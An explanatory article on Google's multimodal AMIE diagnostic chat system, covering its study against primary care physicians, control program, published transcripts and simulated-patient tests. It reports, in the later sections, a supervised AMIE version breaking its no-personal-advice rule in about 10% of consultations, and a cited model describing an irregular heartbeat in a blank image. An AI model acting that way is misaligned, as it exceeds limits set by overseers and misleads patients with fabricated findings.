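# Multimodal AMIE against primary care physicians: the 2026 Nature Medicine study

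## AMIE, the paper and its main result

The Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a Google research system that interviews patients by typed chat, lists possible diagnoses and proposes next steps. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. In May 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study of a newer version, multimodal AMIE, which can also read skin photographs, electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) and clinical documents such as laboratory reports that patients send during the chat. The study compared this version with primary care physicians (PCPs), the general doctors patients see first.

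AMIE scored higher than the primary care physicians on most measures. Actors played the patients in 105 written cases, each run once with AMIE and once with a physician, for 210 consultations in all. Specialist doctors graded the transcripts without knowing which came from AMIE. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, the preprint of the journal article, Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (2025) report that AMIE did better on 7 of 9 measures of how it handled images and documents, and on 29 of 32 other measures, including diagnostic accuracy. They found no measure on which the physicians did better.

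The consultations were simulated, with actors working from scripts and physicians typing into a chat window. In Google's announcement, *AMIE gains vision*, Saab and Freyberg (2025) warned that this set-up under-represents both the complexity of real care and the expertise of clinicians, who had to do without their usual tools. In a later paper from the same research programme, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) write that the text-chat studies may underestimate physicians, who are more used to the telephone or video.

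AMIE led on 29 of the 32 questions, but this count does not show by how much. The questions are also not independent, because the same specialist answered all of them about the same transcript, and a grader who liked a consultation probably gave it higher scores on several questions.

### What a diagnostic conversation involves

A doctor who meets a new patient begins by taking a history. The doctor asks about the current complaint, past illnesses, medicines, and family and social circumstances, then asks about the rest of the body to find symptoms the patient has not thought to mention. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that the history alone yields 60–80% of diagnoses in some settings. Their *Nature* paper, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, describes the earlier, text-only AMIE.

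The doctor uses the patient's answers to form a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the complaint, ordered by likelihood. For chest pain, the list might start with heart disease, followed by acid reflux and a strained muscle. The list guides the rest of the conversation. If a photograph or blood test could help distinguish between two conditions, the doctor asks for it and moves conditions up, down or off the list based on the result. The doctor then makes a plan that covers further investigations, treatment, whether someone needs to see the patient in person, and when to follow up. Throughout the conversation, the doctor also has to keep the patient's trust, because patients who feel brushed off tend to leave things out.

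Much of the difficulty of a consultation is that the doctor has to draw out the relevant information. Tu and colleagues point out that most earlier comparisons of AI with physicians gave both the same fixed input, such as a medical image, and asked them to interpret it. In a consultation, the quality of the diagnosis depends on the quality of the questions asked first.

Medical schools have long tested clinical skills with the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), and licensing bodies around the world use it too. Candidates rotate through timed stations, each with a trained actor playing a patient. The candidate takes the history, examines the patient, interprets results or gives advice while an examiner scores the performance against a fixed checklist. The format suits a comparison between a machine and a doctor because both can be given the same case, and whoever wrote the case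 knows the right answer. Because the patients are actors, an OSCE can show whether specialists consider a plan appropriate, but not whether the plan works. The Google studies ran a remote version by chat, which also removed the physical examination.

### Why patients send pictures

Patients consulting by chat cannot type everything a doctor needs to know. Someone with a rash can say it is red and itchy, but a dermatologist wants to know the shape of the spots, their borders and how they spread over the skin. A patient copying out a blood report may leave out the one value that matters. An ECG is even harder to convey, since hardly anyone outside medicine could describe the tracing.

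Patients can already get around this by photographing the skin or the page and sending it through a messaging app. Saab and colleagues cite reports of doctors and patients using such apps for remote consultations, especially in low- and middle-income countries, where hospitals' online record systems are less common. The practice has drawn objections over confidentiality and over records that never reach the patient's file. NHS England, which runs England's public health service, has allowed it in specific circumstances, such as during the pandemic. Saab and colleagues chose skin photographs, ECGs and clinical documents as the three kinds of material most likely to turn up in remote primary care. They concede that ECGs may remain infrequent in telemedicine, although some wearable devices can now record them. They call any such item an artifact.

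Chat with attachments lets a doctor observe less than a video call, which is the more common form of telemedicine. A photograph shows only what the patient chose to photograph, and the doctor cannot watch the patient breathe or walk.

### The text-only AMIE

Google researchers first described AMIE in January 2024. Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, compared it with 20 primary care physicians on 149 scenarios, the written cases that the patient actors followed. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 24 of 26. The version published in *Nature* in April 2025 reports 159 scenarios, with AMIE ahead on 30 of 32 measures and 25 of 26. It includes ten scenarios in which there was mostly no new disease to find, such as a case of constipation that had already cleared up. The other 149 match the preprint's total,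 so the team seems to have added those ten after the preprint. The changes in the results were small and in AMIE's favour, but they are a reason to attribute the multimodal figures to the 2025 preprint and not to assume that all of them are the same in *Nature Medicine*.

The design was much the same as in the later study. Each actor chatted with AMIE and with a physician in random order, for no more than 20 minutes each time, and both sides had instructions not to reveal whether they were human. Three specialists graded every case. Diagnostic accuracy was measured as top-*k* accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first *k* entries of the list:

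top-*k* accuracy = (cases with the correct diagnosis in the first *k* entries) ÷ (all cases)

AMIE scored higher than the physicians at every *k* from 1 to 10. It had an advantage at the larger values because it listed ten diagnoses, while the physicians listed about five on average, and a longer list is more likely to contain the right answer. List length doesn't affect the score at *k* = 1, where AMIE also led.

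Tu and colleagues then tried to find out why AMIE's lists were more accurate. They gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' consultations and had it draw up a new list from each. A language model scored this comparison. The new lists were about as accurate as those AMIE had made from its own interviews, and both sets were more accurate than the physicians' lists. AMIE apparently drew better conclusions from what patients said, but was no better than the physicians at getting information out of them.

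The specialists saw no significant difference on two measures, the appropriateness of advice to escalate a case and the absence of invented statements. Three other points weaken the overall result. AMIE wrote much longer messages than the physicians did, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain its higher empathy ratings, since a long, well-ordered reply looks like time spent on the patient. In tests with simulated patients, its accuracy fell when the patient had low English literacy. Nearly all the scenarios involved a disease, whereas much of primary care consists of ruling out disease.

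This first AMIE was the product of a good deal of specialised training. Its base model, the general-purpose language model on which the system runs, was Google's PaLM 2. The team trained that model further on medical examination questions, on clinicians' summaries of hospital notes and on a licensed set of 98,919 transcripts of real visits to American doctors, about nine-tenths of which went into training and the rest into validation. Transcripts of real visits are full of interruptions and half-finished sentences, however, and they cover only some of the conditions a doctor might meet. So the team had AMIE generate practice conversations as well, by a method called self-play:

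1. AMIE wrote a patient's story for a given condition, using material from web searches.
2. Copies of AMIE took the parts of patient and doctor and held a consultation, while a third copy decided when it was over.
3. A fourth copy, which had access to the true diagnosis, criticised the doctor's performance.
4. The doctor copy tried again with the same patient, using the criticism. The team ran this revision twice.
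5. The improved conversations went into the next round of training, and the newly trained model started over.

Each round produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions. The team discarded those in which the doctor copy failed to reach an accurate diagnosis.

The earlier system could not view images, so a patient had to describe a rash or type out a laboratory report. Multimodal AMIE can view them, but it is largely a different system. Saab and colleagues built it on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that takes in images as well as text, and did no further medical training on the version they tested against physicians. They focused on a control program around the model, which keeps a record of the patient and decides what should happen next in the conversation. The strong results of 2024 and 2025 therefore support the multimodal system less than the shared name implies, because the new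 study kept the examination but replaced most of the system being examined.

### Publication, funding and code

Saab and Freyberg announced multimodal AMIE on Google's research blog on 1 May 2025. The preprint came out the same month, and the *Nature Medicine* version followed a year later.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, or one of its subsidiaries funded the study. Every author of the preprint is or was an Alphabet employee and may own Alphabet stock. Outside partners, including a university in India, helped to run the consultations, and the specialists graded them blind. Blind grading makes it harder for raters to favour the sponsor's product, but it does not prevent bias in earlier decisions, such as which kinds of case to include and which qualities to score. The company's own researchers had the most influence over those decisions.

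Outsiders cannot rerun the study because Saab and colleagues released neither the code nor the prompts, the written instructions given to the model at each step. They say that the software depends on Google's internal tools and that unsupervised use of such a system in medicine could be dangerous. Another group could build something similar, since the paper describes the control program in some detail, the base model was on sale through Google's cloud service, and the skin photographs and ECGs come from public collections. But if that group got different results, it could not easily tell whether the original finding was fragile or its own prompts were worse.

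Publication took so long that the scores in *Nature Medicine* also come from a dated system, built in early 2025. Its base model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was more than a year old when the journal article appeared. Google already had a successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, when it announced multimodal AMIE. Saab and Freyberg tested the successor on simulated patients, and the share of cases with the correct diagnosis among the first three entries rose from 59% to 65%. The video version of AMIE that Nagda and colleagues described in August 2026 runs on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The published scores probably understate how well the same control program would do with a current model, at least where the limit was the model's ability to read an image or reason about it.

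The research programme has meanwhile spread in several directions. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) surveys them. Google has reported a study in *Nature* of AMIE managing disease after diagnosis, again with patient actors. In October 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced results from a working primary care clinic.

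## How the system conducts a consultation

Multimodal AMIE's control program prompts the model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to assess its notes on the patient, and uses the answers to select whether the next message should be a question, a diagnosis or a request for a photograph. The model then writes the message. Saab and colleagues call this method state-aware reasoning. The "state" is the model's current notes on what the patient has reported, what information is missing, and which conditions could explain the complaint.

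The program takes the conversation through three phases: history taking, diagnosis and management, and follow-up questions. In pseudocode, it runs roughly like this:

```
profile   = name, age, sex
diagnoses = empty list

PHASE 1: HISTORY TAKING
repeat
    read the patient's message
    if it contains an upload, describe the upload's set features
    update profile and its list of knowledge gaps
    after the opening exchanges, update diagnoses (hidden)
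    if the model judges the information sufficient, go to phase 2
    send a question or an upload request aimed at a gap

PHASE 2: DIAGNOSIS AND MANAGEMENT
repeat until the model judges diagnoses validated
    ask for evidence for or against a listed condition
    update diagnoses
present 5 to 10 ranked conditions with the evidence for each
write a management plan and deliver it

PHASE 3: FOLLOW-UP QUESTIONS
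repeat until the patient has no more questions
    answer from the conversation, profile, diagnoses and plan

AFTER THE CHAT
write a report, using web search for the management plan
```

Several of these steps are separate calls to the model, so one reply may take several calls. The patient sees only the final message.

### Taking the history

The patient profile starts almost empty. In the study, AMIE and the physicians received only the patient's name, age and sex, and had to get the rest from the chat. The profile has headings for the main complaint and how it developed, demographic details, past illnesses, family history, social and travel history, medicines and other relevant details. It records the symptoms a patient denies as well as those the patient has, since the absence of fever can be as informative as its presence. It also lists knowledge gaps in order of priority.

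The model also receives the whole conversation, so the profile holds little that the model could not find by rereading. The profile is useful because it lists gaps that the transcript does not state, for example that nobody has asked about medicines.

After the first few exchanges, the model starts to draft a differential diagnosis, which the program does not yet show the patient. A decision module then determines whether to ask more questions. This module is a separate call in which Gemini reads the conversation and the draft and assesses whether there is enough information for a reasonable differential diagnosis.

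*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related version of AMIE, also running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, that takes a history but leaves the diagnosis to a supervising physician. Each reply depends on the conversation so far, instructions for the current phase, and a summary of the patient that the model rewrites before every reply. The system leaves the first phase when the model determines that it has enough information for an initial list of possible diagnoses, or when the conversation reaches a maximum number of turns, which prevents the phase from continuing indefinitely.

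If multimodal AMIE needs more information, it writes a question about a gap in the profile or an uncertainty in the diagnosis list. It can also request an upload, which should be a photograph for a rash, or an ECG for heart symptoms if the patient has one. It can request another photograph from a different angle or in better light, or an older one that shows how the rash used to look.

AMIE did not always ask for images or test results when it should have. Saab and colleagues published three full AMIE transcripts, and AMIE asked for a picture without a cue from the patient in only one of them, about bumps on a woman's forearm. In another, a woman with fatigue attached her blood results to her first message. In the third, AMIE asked a man with chest pain, which he rated 8 out of 10, eight rounds of questions and summarised his case without asking whether he had an ECG. It asked to see one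 only after he mentioned a report from a diagnostic centre. Three transcripts are too few to show how often this happened, particularly as Saab and colleagues chose cases that AMIE diagnosed correctly.

### Giving the diagnosis and the plan

In the second phase, AMIE checks its hidden list by asking questions that could support or count against particular conditions. Another decision module determines when the list is sound enough to share. AMIE then presents five to ten conditions in order of likelihood and explains each with evidence from the conversation, including anything visible in the uploads. Next, it writes a management plan with recommended tests and treatment. It can deliver the plan over several messages, which lets the patient raise concerns along the way.

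In the third phase, AMIE answers remaining questions and can return to a photograph or test result to explain a point. The conversation ends when the patient has no more questions and AMIE has communicated the plan.

The published conversations follow this outline loosely. The woman with bumps on her forearm mentioned early on that each had a small dent in the middle, and AMIE called this a key detail. In its twelfth message, it named a single diagnosis, molluscum contagiosum (a viral skin infection), instead of giving a ranked list. It asked further questions to narrow down the possibilities only after that, although the outline puts such questions before the diagnosis. It asked whether she had been swimming in public pools, but she had already said that she went about twice a week, so either the profile did not include this or the model did not use it.

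In the same conversation, AMIE told the woman three times before giving the diagnosis that it would review her case and then share its thoughts. Each time, it sent nothing more until she wrote again. The program apparently sends one message for each message from the patient, so it could not follow up unprompted.

AMIE told the woman with fatigue that her results pointed to an underactive thyroid. It gave the man with chest pain two specific possibilities, inflamed rib cartilage and a muscle strain, along with two broad categories. AMIE listed five to ten conditions only in the reports it wrote afterwards.

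### The report after the chat

When the conversation ends, the program has the model fill in a structured report from the full dialogue, the uploads and the final notes. The report has three parts:

- **Diagnosis:** the most probable condition, followed by plausible alternatives in order of likelihood.
- **Management plan:** tests, advice to the patient, whether the case needs a video call or a visit in person, and whether, when and why to follow up.
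- **Artifact findings:** whatever the model saw in the uploads that mattered for the diagnosis or the plan.

The model searches the web while it writes the management plan, so that the plan can draw on current medical guidelines. Saab and colleagues describe web search only at this step, so the advice in the chat seems to rest on what the model learned in training and what the patient provided.

In all three published cases, the report lists ten conditions. For the man with chest pain, they include a blood clot in the lung and a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. AMIE had mentioned neither to him, although it had advised him to see a doctor in person and said he might need further tests. There can be good reasons not to mention every unlikely danger to a worried patient. But Saab and colleagues calculated diagnostic accuracy from the lists in the reports, not from what AMIE told patients.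 The physicians filled in the same form after their own consultations.

A system could also use a report of this kind to hand a case to a human doctor, and Vedadi and colleagues built theirs around that use. Their model writes a standard medical note in stages, first summarising what the patient said and any objective findings, then working out a diagnosis and a plan. A physician can edit the note and must approve the message to the patient before it is sent.

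### How AMIE reads an upload

When a patient sends a picture, the program instructs the model to describe particular features before making a diagnosis. For skin, these include the form and colour of the spots or patches and their distribution over the body. For an ECG, they include the heart rate, the rhythm, the main waves and the intervals between them.

The description turns the picture into text that later steps can use. If the model writes that the spots form a line, it can add this to the profile, weigh it against each condition on the list and refer to it when it explains the diagnosis. Saab and colleagues wanted to make sure the model picked out the important features. The picture also stays in the conversation history, so the model doesn't have to rely on the description alone.

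AMIE read the ECG of the man with chest pain in unusual detail, describing eight standard features of the tracing: heart rate, rhythm, P waves, PR interval, QRS complex, ST segment, T wave and QT interval. It described all of them as normal. The man had also typed that the pain was in one spot and grew worse when he pressed on it or breathed in deeply. AMIE concluded from the ECG and these symptoms that a heart problem was less likely.

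The reading was less exact than it looks. AMIE described the heart rate as normal but gave no figure for it or for the lengths of the intervals. It was judging an image of the tracing by its appearance. A mistake at this stage can also affect the rest of the consultation. If the model wrongly describes an ST segment as normal, that description becomes evidence against a heart attack, and nothing in the published outline requires the model to check it again.

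An upload can also go unused for a while, as happened with the woman with fatigue. Her first message included blood results showing a thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) level of 10.0, against a normal range of 0.4 to 4.0, and low levels of two thyroid hormones. AMIE acknowledged the blood work, then asked four rounds of questions and wrote a summary that left the results out. At that point, its hidden notes still listed thyroid tests among the knowledge gaps. AMIE discussed the values only when she asked it to explain them, and the program then stopped treating them as a gap.

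The case turned out well because an underactive thyroid was already at the top of the hidden list and the patient asked the right question. But one of the profile's main purposes is to track missing information, and it listed as missing something the patient had sent at the start. It also listed her constipation and weight gain as missing, though she had already described both.

### A scabies case, step by step

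Saab and colleagues also published part of a consultation with AMIE's hidden notes. The patient was a woman with small, red, raised spots on her palms and wrists and between her fingers. The spots seemed to form a line and itched badly, especially at night. She had a similar rash around her waist and navel, and her husband had started to itch too.

AMIE had no photograph yet, and its notes listed this as a gap. Its next message asked for pictures of her hands and her waist, and whether she had tried any creams or remedies. She sent a picture and replied that ice packs and cool water gave her some relief. The notes changed as follows:

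| | Before the photograph | After the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Patient summary | Small, raised, red spots on the hands, which have spread to the waist and navel | The same, with a note that the patient has sent images of her hands |
| Knowledge gaps | The exact cause of the rash; no images | Both resolved |
| Hidden diagnosis list | Scabies (suspected), lice, contact dermatitis | Scabies (probable), lice, contact dermatitis |

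Scabies is an infestation of the skin by mites, and contact dermatitis is a reaction to something that has touched the skin. Scabies was already first on the list before the photograph, and the order stayed the same, but the model's confidence in scabies increased. According to the notes, this was because the photograph confirmed the line of spots and the husband's itching suggested something contagious.

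AMIE told the patient what it could see in the picture, including the line, then asked whether her husband had a similar rash and whether either of them had travelled or been exposed to new surroundings or products. These questions follow from the list, since a matching rash on the husband would fit scabies, which spreads through close contact, and a new soap or detergent would point towards contact dermatitis. The patient said her husband did have a similar rash and she had used no new products. She added that she volunteered at a homeless shelter with a recent lice outbreak, which gave AMIE some reason to keep the second condition on the list.

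In this example, the loop worked much as Saab and colleagues intended. AMIE identified missing information, requested it, updated its notes and chose a relevant next question. But it can also treat a gap as filled too readily. It had asked for a picture of the waist as well, but recorded only pictures of the hands and did not ask again in its next message. It also marked the exact cause of the rash as resolved in its notes, although scabies was only the probable diagnosis and two alternatives remained on the list.

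### What "uncertainty" means here

Saab and colleagues write that uncertainty about the diagnosis guides AMIE's questions. In medicine and statistics, this could mean a calculation. A program could give each condition a probability, work out how each possible answer to a question would change those probabilities, and ask the question that it expects to reduce the uncertainty most. For a condition *D* and a new finding *F*, the basic step is Bayes' rule:

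P(*D* given *F*) = P(*F* given *D*) × P(*D*) ÷ P(*F*)

Under the rule, a finding should raise the probability of a condition if it is more common among people with that condition than among patients in general.

Saab and colleagues describe no such calculation. AMIE's language model judges how uncertain it is and expresses this in words. In the scabies case, it first called the condition "suspected" and later "probable", but the notes give no percentage for either. The decision modules similarly prompt the model to judge whether it has enough information, or whether the list is sound enough to share, and the program acts on the answer. Vedadi and colleagues' system likewise finishes checking its list when its confidence is "high", but they don't give a number for this.

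A verbal judgement has some advantages. Nobody has reliable figures for how often every combination of symptoms occurs with every disease, and doctors mostly reason in words such as "likely". A language model can also use details that are hard to fit into a formula, such as the way a patient describes a pain.

A word such as "probable" is harder to check than a numerical probability. If AMIE gave many diagnoses a probability of 80%, researchers could count whether about 80% of them were right. To check "probable" in the same way, they would first have to establish how the model uses the word. A hospital that wanted the system to be more cautious would also have to reword the instructions and test whether the model's behaviour changed in the right way, whereas with numerical probabilities it could raise a threshold from 80% to 90%.

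### Why a program and not a long prompt

A separate program guides Gemini through the consultation, although one long set of instructions would have been simpler. Saab and colleagues concede that such a prompt could have worked fairly well, since current models are good at following complex instructions, but they expected the program to be more dependable in a task where mistakes can harm patients. With a long prompt, the model has to keep track of where it is in the consultation, what it still needs to find out and when to move on, while also writing a suitable reply. The program gives it these jobs one at a time and stores the results.

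A language model can sometimes reach the right diagnosis after a few messages, but clinicians told the team that they still preferred it to gather information thoroughly first. This is partly why the phases delay the diagnosis. Saab and colleagues also cite research showing that conversations between patients and clinicians tend to follow this order, with clinicians collecting information early and giving it later. In their tests with simulated patients, the program generally led to better diagnoses than instructions alone.

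A program of this kind can fix the order of the steps, but it can't guarantee what the model does within each one, as the repeated question about swimming pools shows. Vedadi and colleagues ran into a similar limit. Their system was not supposed to give patients individual medical advice, and they judged that telling the model so was not enough, because a worried patient might press for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful might provide one. They added a second agent to check each message and rewrite it if necessary, up to three times. This agent was also a language model and could make mistakes, and even with it AMIE kept to the rule in only 90% of the consultations.

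Saab and colleagues also chose to use the standard model without further medical training. They had tried such training, with mixed results. It takes a lot of computing power and can damage abilities the model already has, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Using the standard version also makes it easier to replace the model when a better one comes out. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, started from the same set-up for a trial in a working clinic and moved it to Gemini 2.5 Pro, again with no extra medical training. The move required them to revise the instructions and phases, using feedback from clinicians and conversations with simulated patients.

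### When new facts arrive after the plan

Saab and colleagues note that, because its phases are fixed, AMIE may respond poorly if a patient reveals an allergy, or another reason to avoid a treatment, after it has given its plan.

Suppose AMIE has suggested penicillin for an infection, and the patient then mentions a bad reaction to it years ago. A doctor would change the plan. AMIE is by then in its third phase, where it answers questions about the plan it has already given. The program can add the allergy to the profile, and the model may well respond sensibly because it can read the whole conversation, but the outline has no step that sends the program back to reconsider the treatment. The model writes the report afterwards from the full conversation, so the report might contain a corrected plan, but the patient could already have left the chat with the old advice.

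Asking about allergies early would make this less likely. AMIE did so with the woman with forearm bumps and the man with chest pain. It did not ask the woman with fatigue, although it later told her about levothyroxine, the usual drug for an underactive thyroid. The profile Saab and colleagues describe has no separate heading for allergies, which may make the question easier to miss.

Later versions of AMIE are more flexible. The clinic version, used by Brodeur and colleagues, has five phases. Before giving an assessment, it summarises the case and asks the patient for corrections, which gives the patient another chance to mention an allergy. Multimodal AMIE gave such a summary in two of the three published transcripts, but in the clinic version it is a regular step. The clinic version can also revise its assessment in some cases during the final phase, while the patient is still asking questions.

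In the video version, Nagda and colleagues divide the work among three agents. One talks to the patient, one watches and listens for signs of illness, and a planner maintains the diagnosis, the management plan and a list of goals, such as finding out when a pain began, having the patient move a shoulder, or advising urgent care if breathlessness gets worse. The planner can add, remove or reorder goals throughout the conversation, so a late mention of an allergy could lead it to change the plan at its next update. It runs in the background, at most once every ten seconds, to avoid holding up the conversation. The talking agent's plan can therefore be slightly out of date, so Nagda and colleagues instruct the agent to deal with any mismatch as it speaks.

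## Tests with simulated patients during development

While Saab and colleagues were building multimodal AMIE, they tested it without human patients or physicians. They first checked how well Gemini could read skin photographs, ECGs and clinical documents. They then ran complete consultations in which Gemini wrote both the patient's and AMIE's messages and graded the result. These tests helped the team choose the base model and design the control program. They also provide the only direct evidence that the control program helps, because the later study with patient actors did not test AMIE without it.

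### Reading photographs, tracings and documents

The reading tests compared Gemini 1.5 Flash, the larger 1.5 Pro, and the newer 2.0 Flash. The tests ran each model on four collections, without any conversation.

| Collection | Material | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCIN (Skin Condition Image Network) | Over 10,000 skin photographs from American internet users | List likely diagnoses from the photograph and details such as age and symptoms | Top-1, top-3 and top-10 accuracy |
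| PTB-XL | About 22,000 ten-second ECG recordings with labels checked by cardiologists | List up to ten likely diagnoses from an image of the tracing and some patient details | Top-1, top-3 and top-10 accuracy |
| ECG-QA | Questions about PTB-XL recordings, about 41,000 of them for testing | Answer a question about one ECG image, for example about the heart's electrical axis | Exact match with the reference answer |
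| ClinicalDoc-QA | 81 anonymised clinical notes, shown as images of pages | Answer a question about the note, for example what the haemoglobin result was | Exact match with the reference answer |

The first three collections are public. The team made ClinicalDoc-QA from a private store of about 21,000 notes and records. Software generated the questions and answers, and clinical staff corrected them. For the diagnosis lists, the team used a language model to check whether each entry meant the same as the reference label, so synonyms and odd spellings did not count as errors.

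As expected, the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro beat 1.5 Flash on all four collections. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched or beat 1.5 Pro despite being smaller. It was also fast and good at conversation, and the team chose it as AMIE's base model. Saab and colleagues judged its reading of skin photographs and documents robust, and described its ECG results, which were only slightly better than its predecessors', as sufficient for a baseline.

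Two of these tests measured less than their names suggest. The SCIN task supplied the patient's symptoms along with the picture, so a model could use both to reach a diagnosis. ClinicalDoc-QA tested whether a model could find a value on a page when asked for it, but not whether it would use the value unprompted. AMIE failed to do this for the woman with fatigue.

### Why ECG images were the hardest

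PTB-XL stores each ECG as a series of numbers. The team turned these into pictures with the program ECG-Image-Kit, and a clinician checked that the pictures were faithful. This made the test realistic, because a patient in a chat would also send a picture, but a picture loses some of the signal's fine detail. The model also had to name the diagnosis without a list of options, which is harder than the usual PTB-XL task.

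Reading an ECG depends largely on measurement, so a model can't rely on its general look as it might with a rash. On standard ECG paper, each 1 mm square represents 0.04 seconds across and 0.1 millivolts up. A rise of one or two squares in the ST segment, just after the main spike, can be a sign of a heart attack, but only if it appears in neighbouring leads, the separate views of the heart that make up the tracing.

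Other researchers have since found the same weakness in newer models. In *Physiology-Aware CNN and Zero-Shot Multimodal LLMs for ECG Image Classification*, Ahammad, Abbott and Dorraki (2026) asked GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify 1,488 ECG images as normal or abnormal. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen abnormal ECG a higher abnormality score than a randomly chosen normal one. All three models scored between 0.51 and 0.53, with or without grid lines on the image, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With the grid, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 38% of the abnormal ECGs.

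The pictures contained the necessary information. Image-recognition networks that Ahammad and colleagues trained on the same kind of picture scored 0.92 to 0.94, and about 0.85 on PTB-XL recordings from a different source. The general-purpose models had no such training, and they were given no worked examples or information about the patient. The researchers caution that their result may not hold for systems with ECG training or special tools.

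*Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics* tests separate parts of ECG interpretation. Five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each read 13 ECGs five times. Their overall accuracy on six classification tasks ranged from 52.3% to 64.9%. They did best at classifying the width of the main spike (66.2% to 90.8% correct) and worst at classifying the ST segment and the T wave that follows it (20.0% to 41.5%). Their heart rate estimates were off by 15 to 47 beats per minute on average. The sample is small, but the poor results on the ST segment and T wave are worrying because doctors look there for signs of a heart attack. In *CardioBench* (2026), a broader test of language models on cardiovascular care, models scored lowest on ECG interpretation, with an average of 17.25 and a best score of 20.15. Scores for other cardiovascular images ranged from 35.19 to 51.68.

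A fluent description is also poor evidence that a model has read the tracing. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) documents an exchange in which a model received a blank image in place of an ECG. The model first replied that it could see no tracing. It later wrote that it could "now distinguish an ECG tracing" and described an irregular heartbeat in detail, then went back to calling the image empty. AMIE's eight-point description of the ECG from the man with chest pain may well have been accurate, but its level of detail is not evidence that it was.

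### Disagreement over skin photographs

Skin photographs raise a different problem because the reference answers are uncertain. The dermatologists who labeled the photographs in SCIN saw only the images and what the contributors had reported, and they often disagreed.

In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) used 78 SCIN cases that three dermatologists had each reviewed. They compared each dermatologist's diagnoses with those of the other two, then compared three AI models' diagnoses with those of the same pair. The dermatologist's first choice matched the pair's joint first choice 28.6% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash's did so 29.1% of the time. At least one of the dermatologist's listed diagnoses appeared on at least one of the pair's lists 74.4% of the time, compared with 68.4% for Gemini.

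These cases were harder than average, and the scoring gave no credit for near misses, such as naming the right fungal infection but the wrong part of the body, so the percentages are not comparable with AMIE's. They do suggest that no system could get close to 100% on SCIN, since the experts who supplied the answers would not score that high themselves.

Dolphin and Knowles also ran each model with and without the patient's details. With the details, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on all four of their measures, while Gemini 3 Flash got worse on all four. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few cases, but extra information evidently does not always help a model.

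Their result on confidence matters more for AMIE. Each model rated its confidence in its first diagnosis at a little over 4 out of 5 on average, with little variation between cases. For Gemini, the correlation between this rating and the dermatologists' own confidence was 0.08, close to zero. AMIE's control program relies on Gemini to judge when it has enough information, so if AMIE's older model had the same fault, the program would tend to move on as readily in a hard case as in an easy one. A model that has just interviewed the patient may rate its confidence more accurately than one given a single picture, but Saab and colleagues did not report a test of this.

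### How a simulated consultation worked

Each simulated consultation started from a patient profile. For skin cases, the pictures and most of the facts were real. They came from SCIN and from PAD-UFES-20, a public collection of smartphone photographs of skin lesions. Both datasets record details such as age, symptoms and medical history. For document cases, outside partners invented the patients and their paperwork. The same partners also wrote scenarios for the study with patient actors.

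The ECG cases needed more invented detail, because PTB-XL gives only the patient's age and sex. Gemini 2.0 Flash searched the web for the condition named in the ECG's label and made up symptoms, a medical history and risk factors to fit it.

Gemini then turned each profile into a scenario that left out the diagnosis. The scenario described how the patient would open the conversation, what they would reveal only if asked, what they feared and hoped for, and which questions they would ask the doctor. The team gave the model examples to imitate and steered it towards a range of ethnic backgrounds and occupations.

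Two agents, each a language model with its own instructions, then held the consultation. The doctor agent was AMIE with its control program. The patient agent had to follow the scenario, answer truthfully in short, casual messages, and avoid revealing all the information at once. If the doctor agent asked for a photograph, ECG or document that was part of the scenario, the patient agent could upload it. The conversation ran until it reached a natural end or a maximum number of turns, and AMIE then wrote its usual report.

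Finally, an auto-rater, a language model that scores consultations in place of a human, graded the transcript and the report. The auto-rater was again Gemini 2.0 Flash, this time given the true diagnosis. It checked whether that diagnosis was in the top one, three or ten on AMIE's list. It scored information gathering from 1 to 5, based on open questions, attentive listening, interest in the patient's concerns and clear summaries. It also scored the management plan from 1 to 5 for good practice and safety, including whether AMIE sent emergencies to hospital.

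The last score was a yes-or-no rating of whether AMIE made any fabricated statements. The definition included details the patient never gave, facts AMIE recalled incorrectly, claims to have access to patient records, and medicines that do not exist. It did not specifically mention describing something absent from an image, which is the main way a system that reads images could make things up.

### With and without the control program

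To measure what the control program contributed, Saab and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system. The reduced version used the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and had instructions for the relevant medical field, but it lacked the phases and the questions aimed at gaps and uncertainties. The table below shows the reduced version's figure before each arrow and the full version's after it.

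| | PAD-UFES-20 (skin) | SCIN (skin) | Clinical documents | PTB-XL (ECG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 0.75 → 0.84 | 0.49 → 0.54 | 0.89 → 0.98 | 0.20 → 0.28 |
| Top-3 accuracy | 0.79 → 0.85 | 0.54 → 0.61 | 0.93 → 0.98 | 0.32 → 0.44 |
| Top-10 accuracy | 0.86 → 0.90 | 0.71 → 0.74 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.46 → 0.61 |
| Information gathering (1–5) | 4.00 → 4.05 | 3.99 → 4.02 | 4.00 → 4.17 | 4.00 → 4.03 |
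| Management plan (1–5) | 4.14 → 4.18 | 3.60 → 3.89 | 4.48 → 4.57 | 3.60 → 3.64 |
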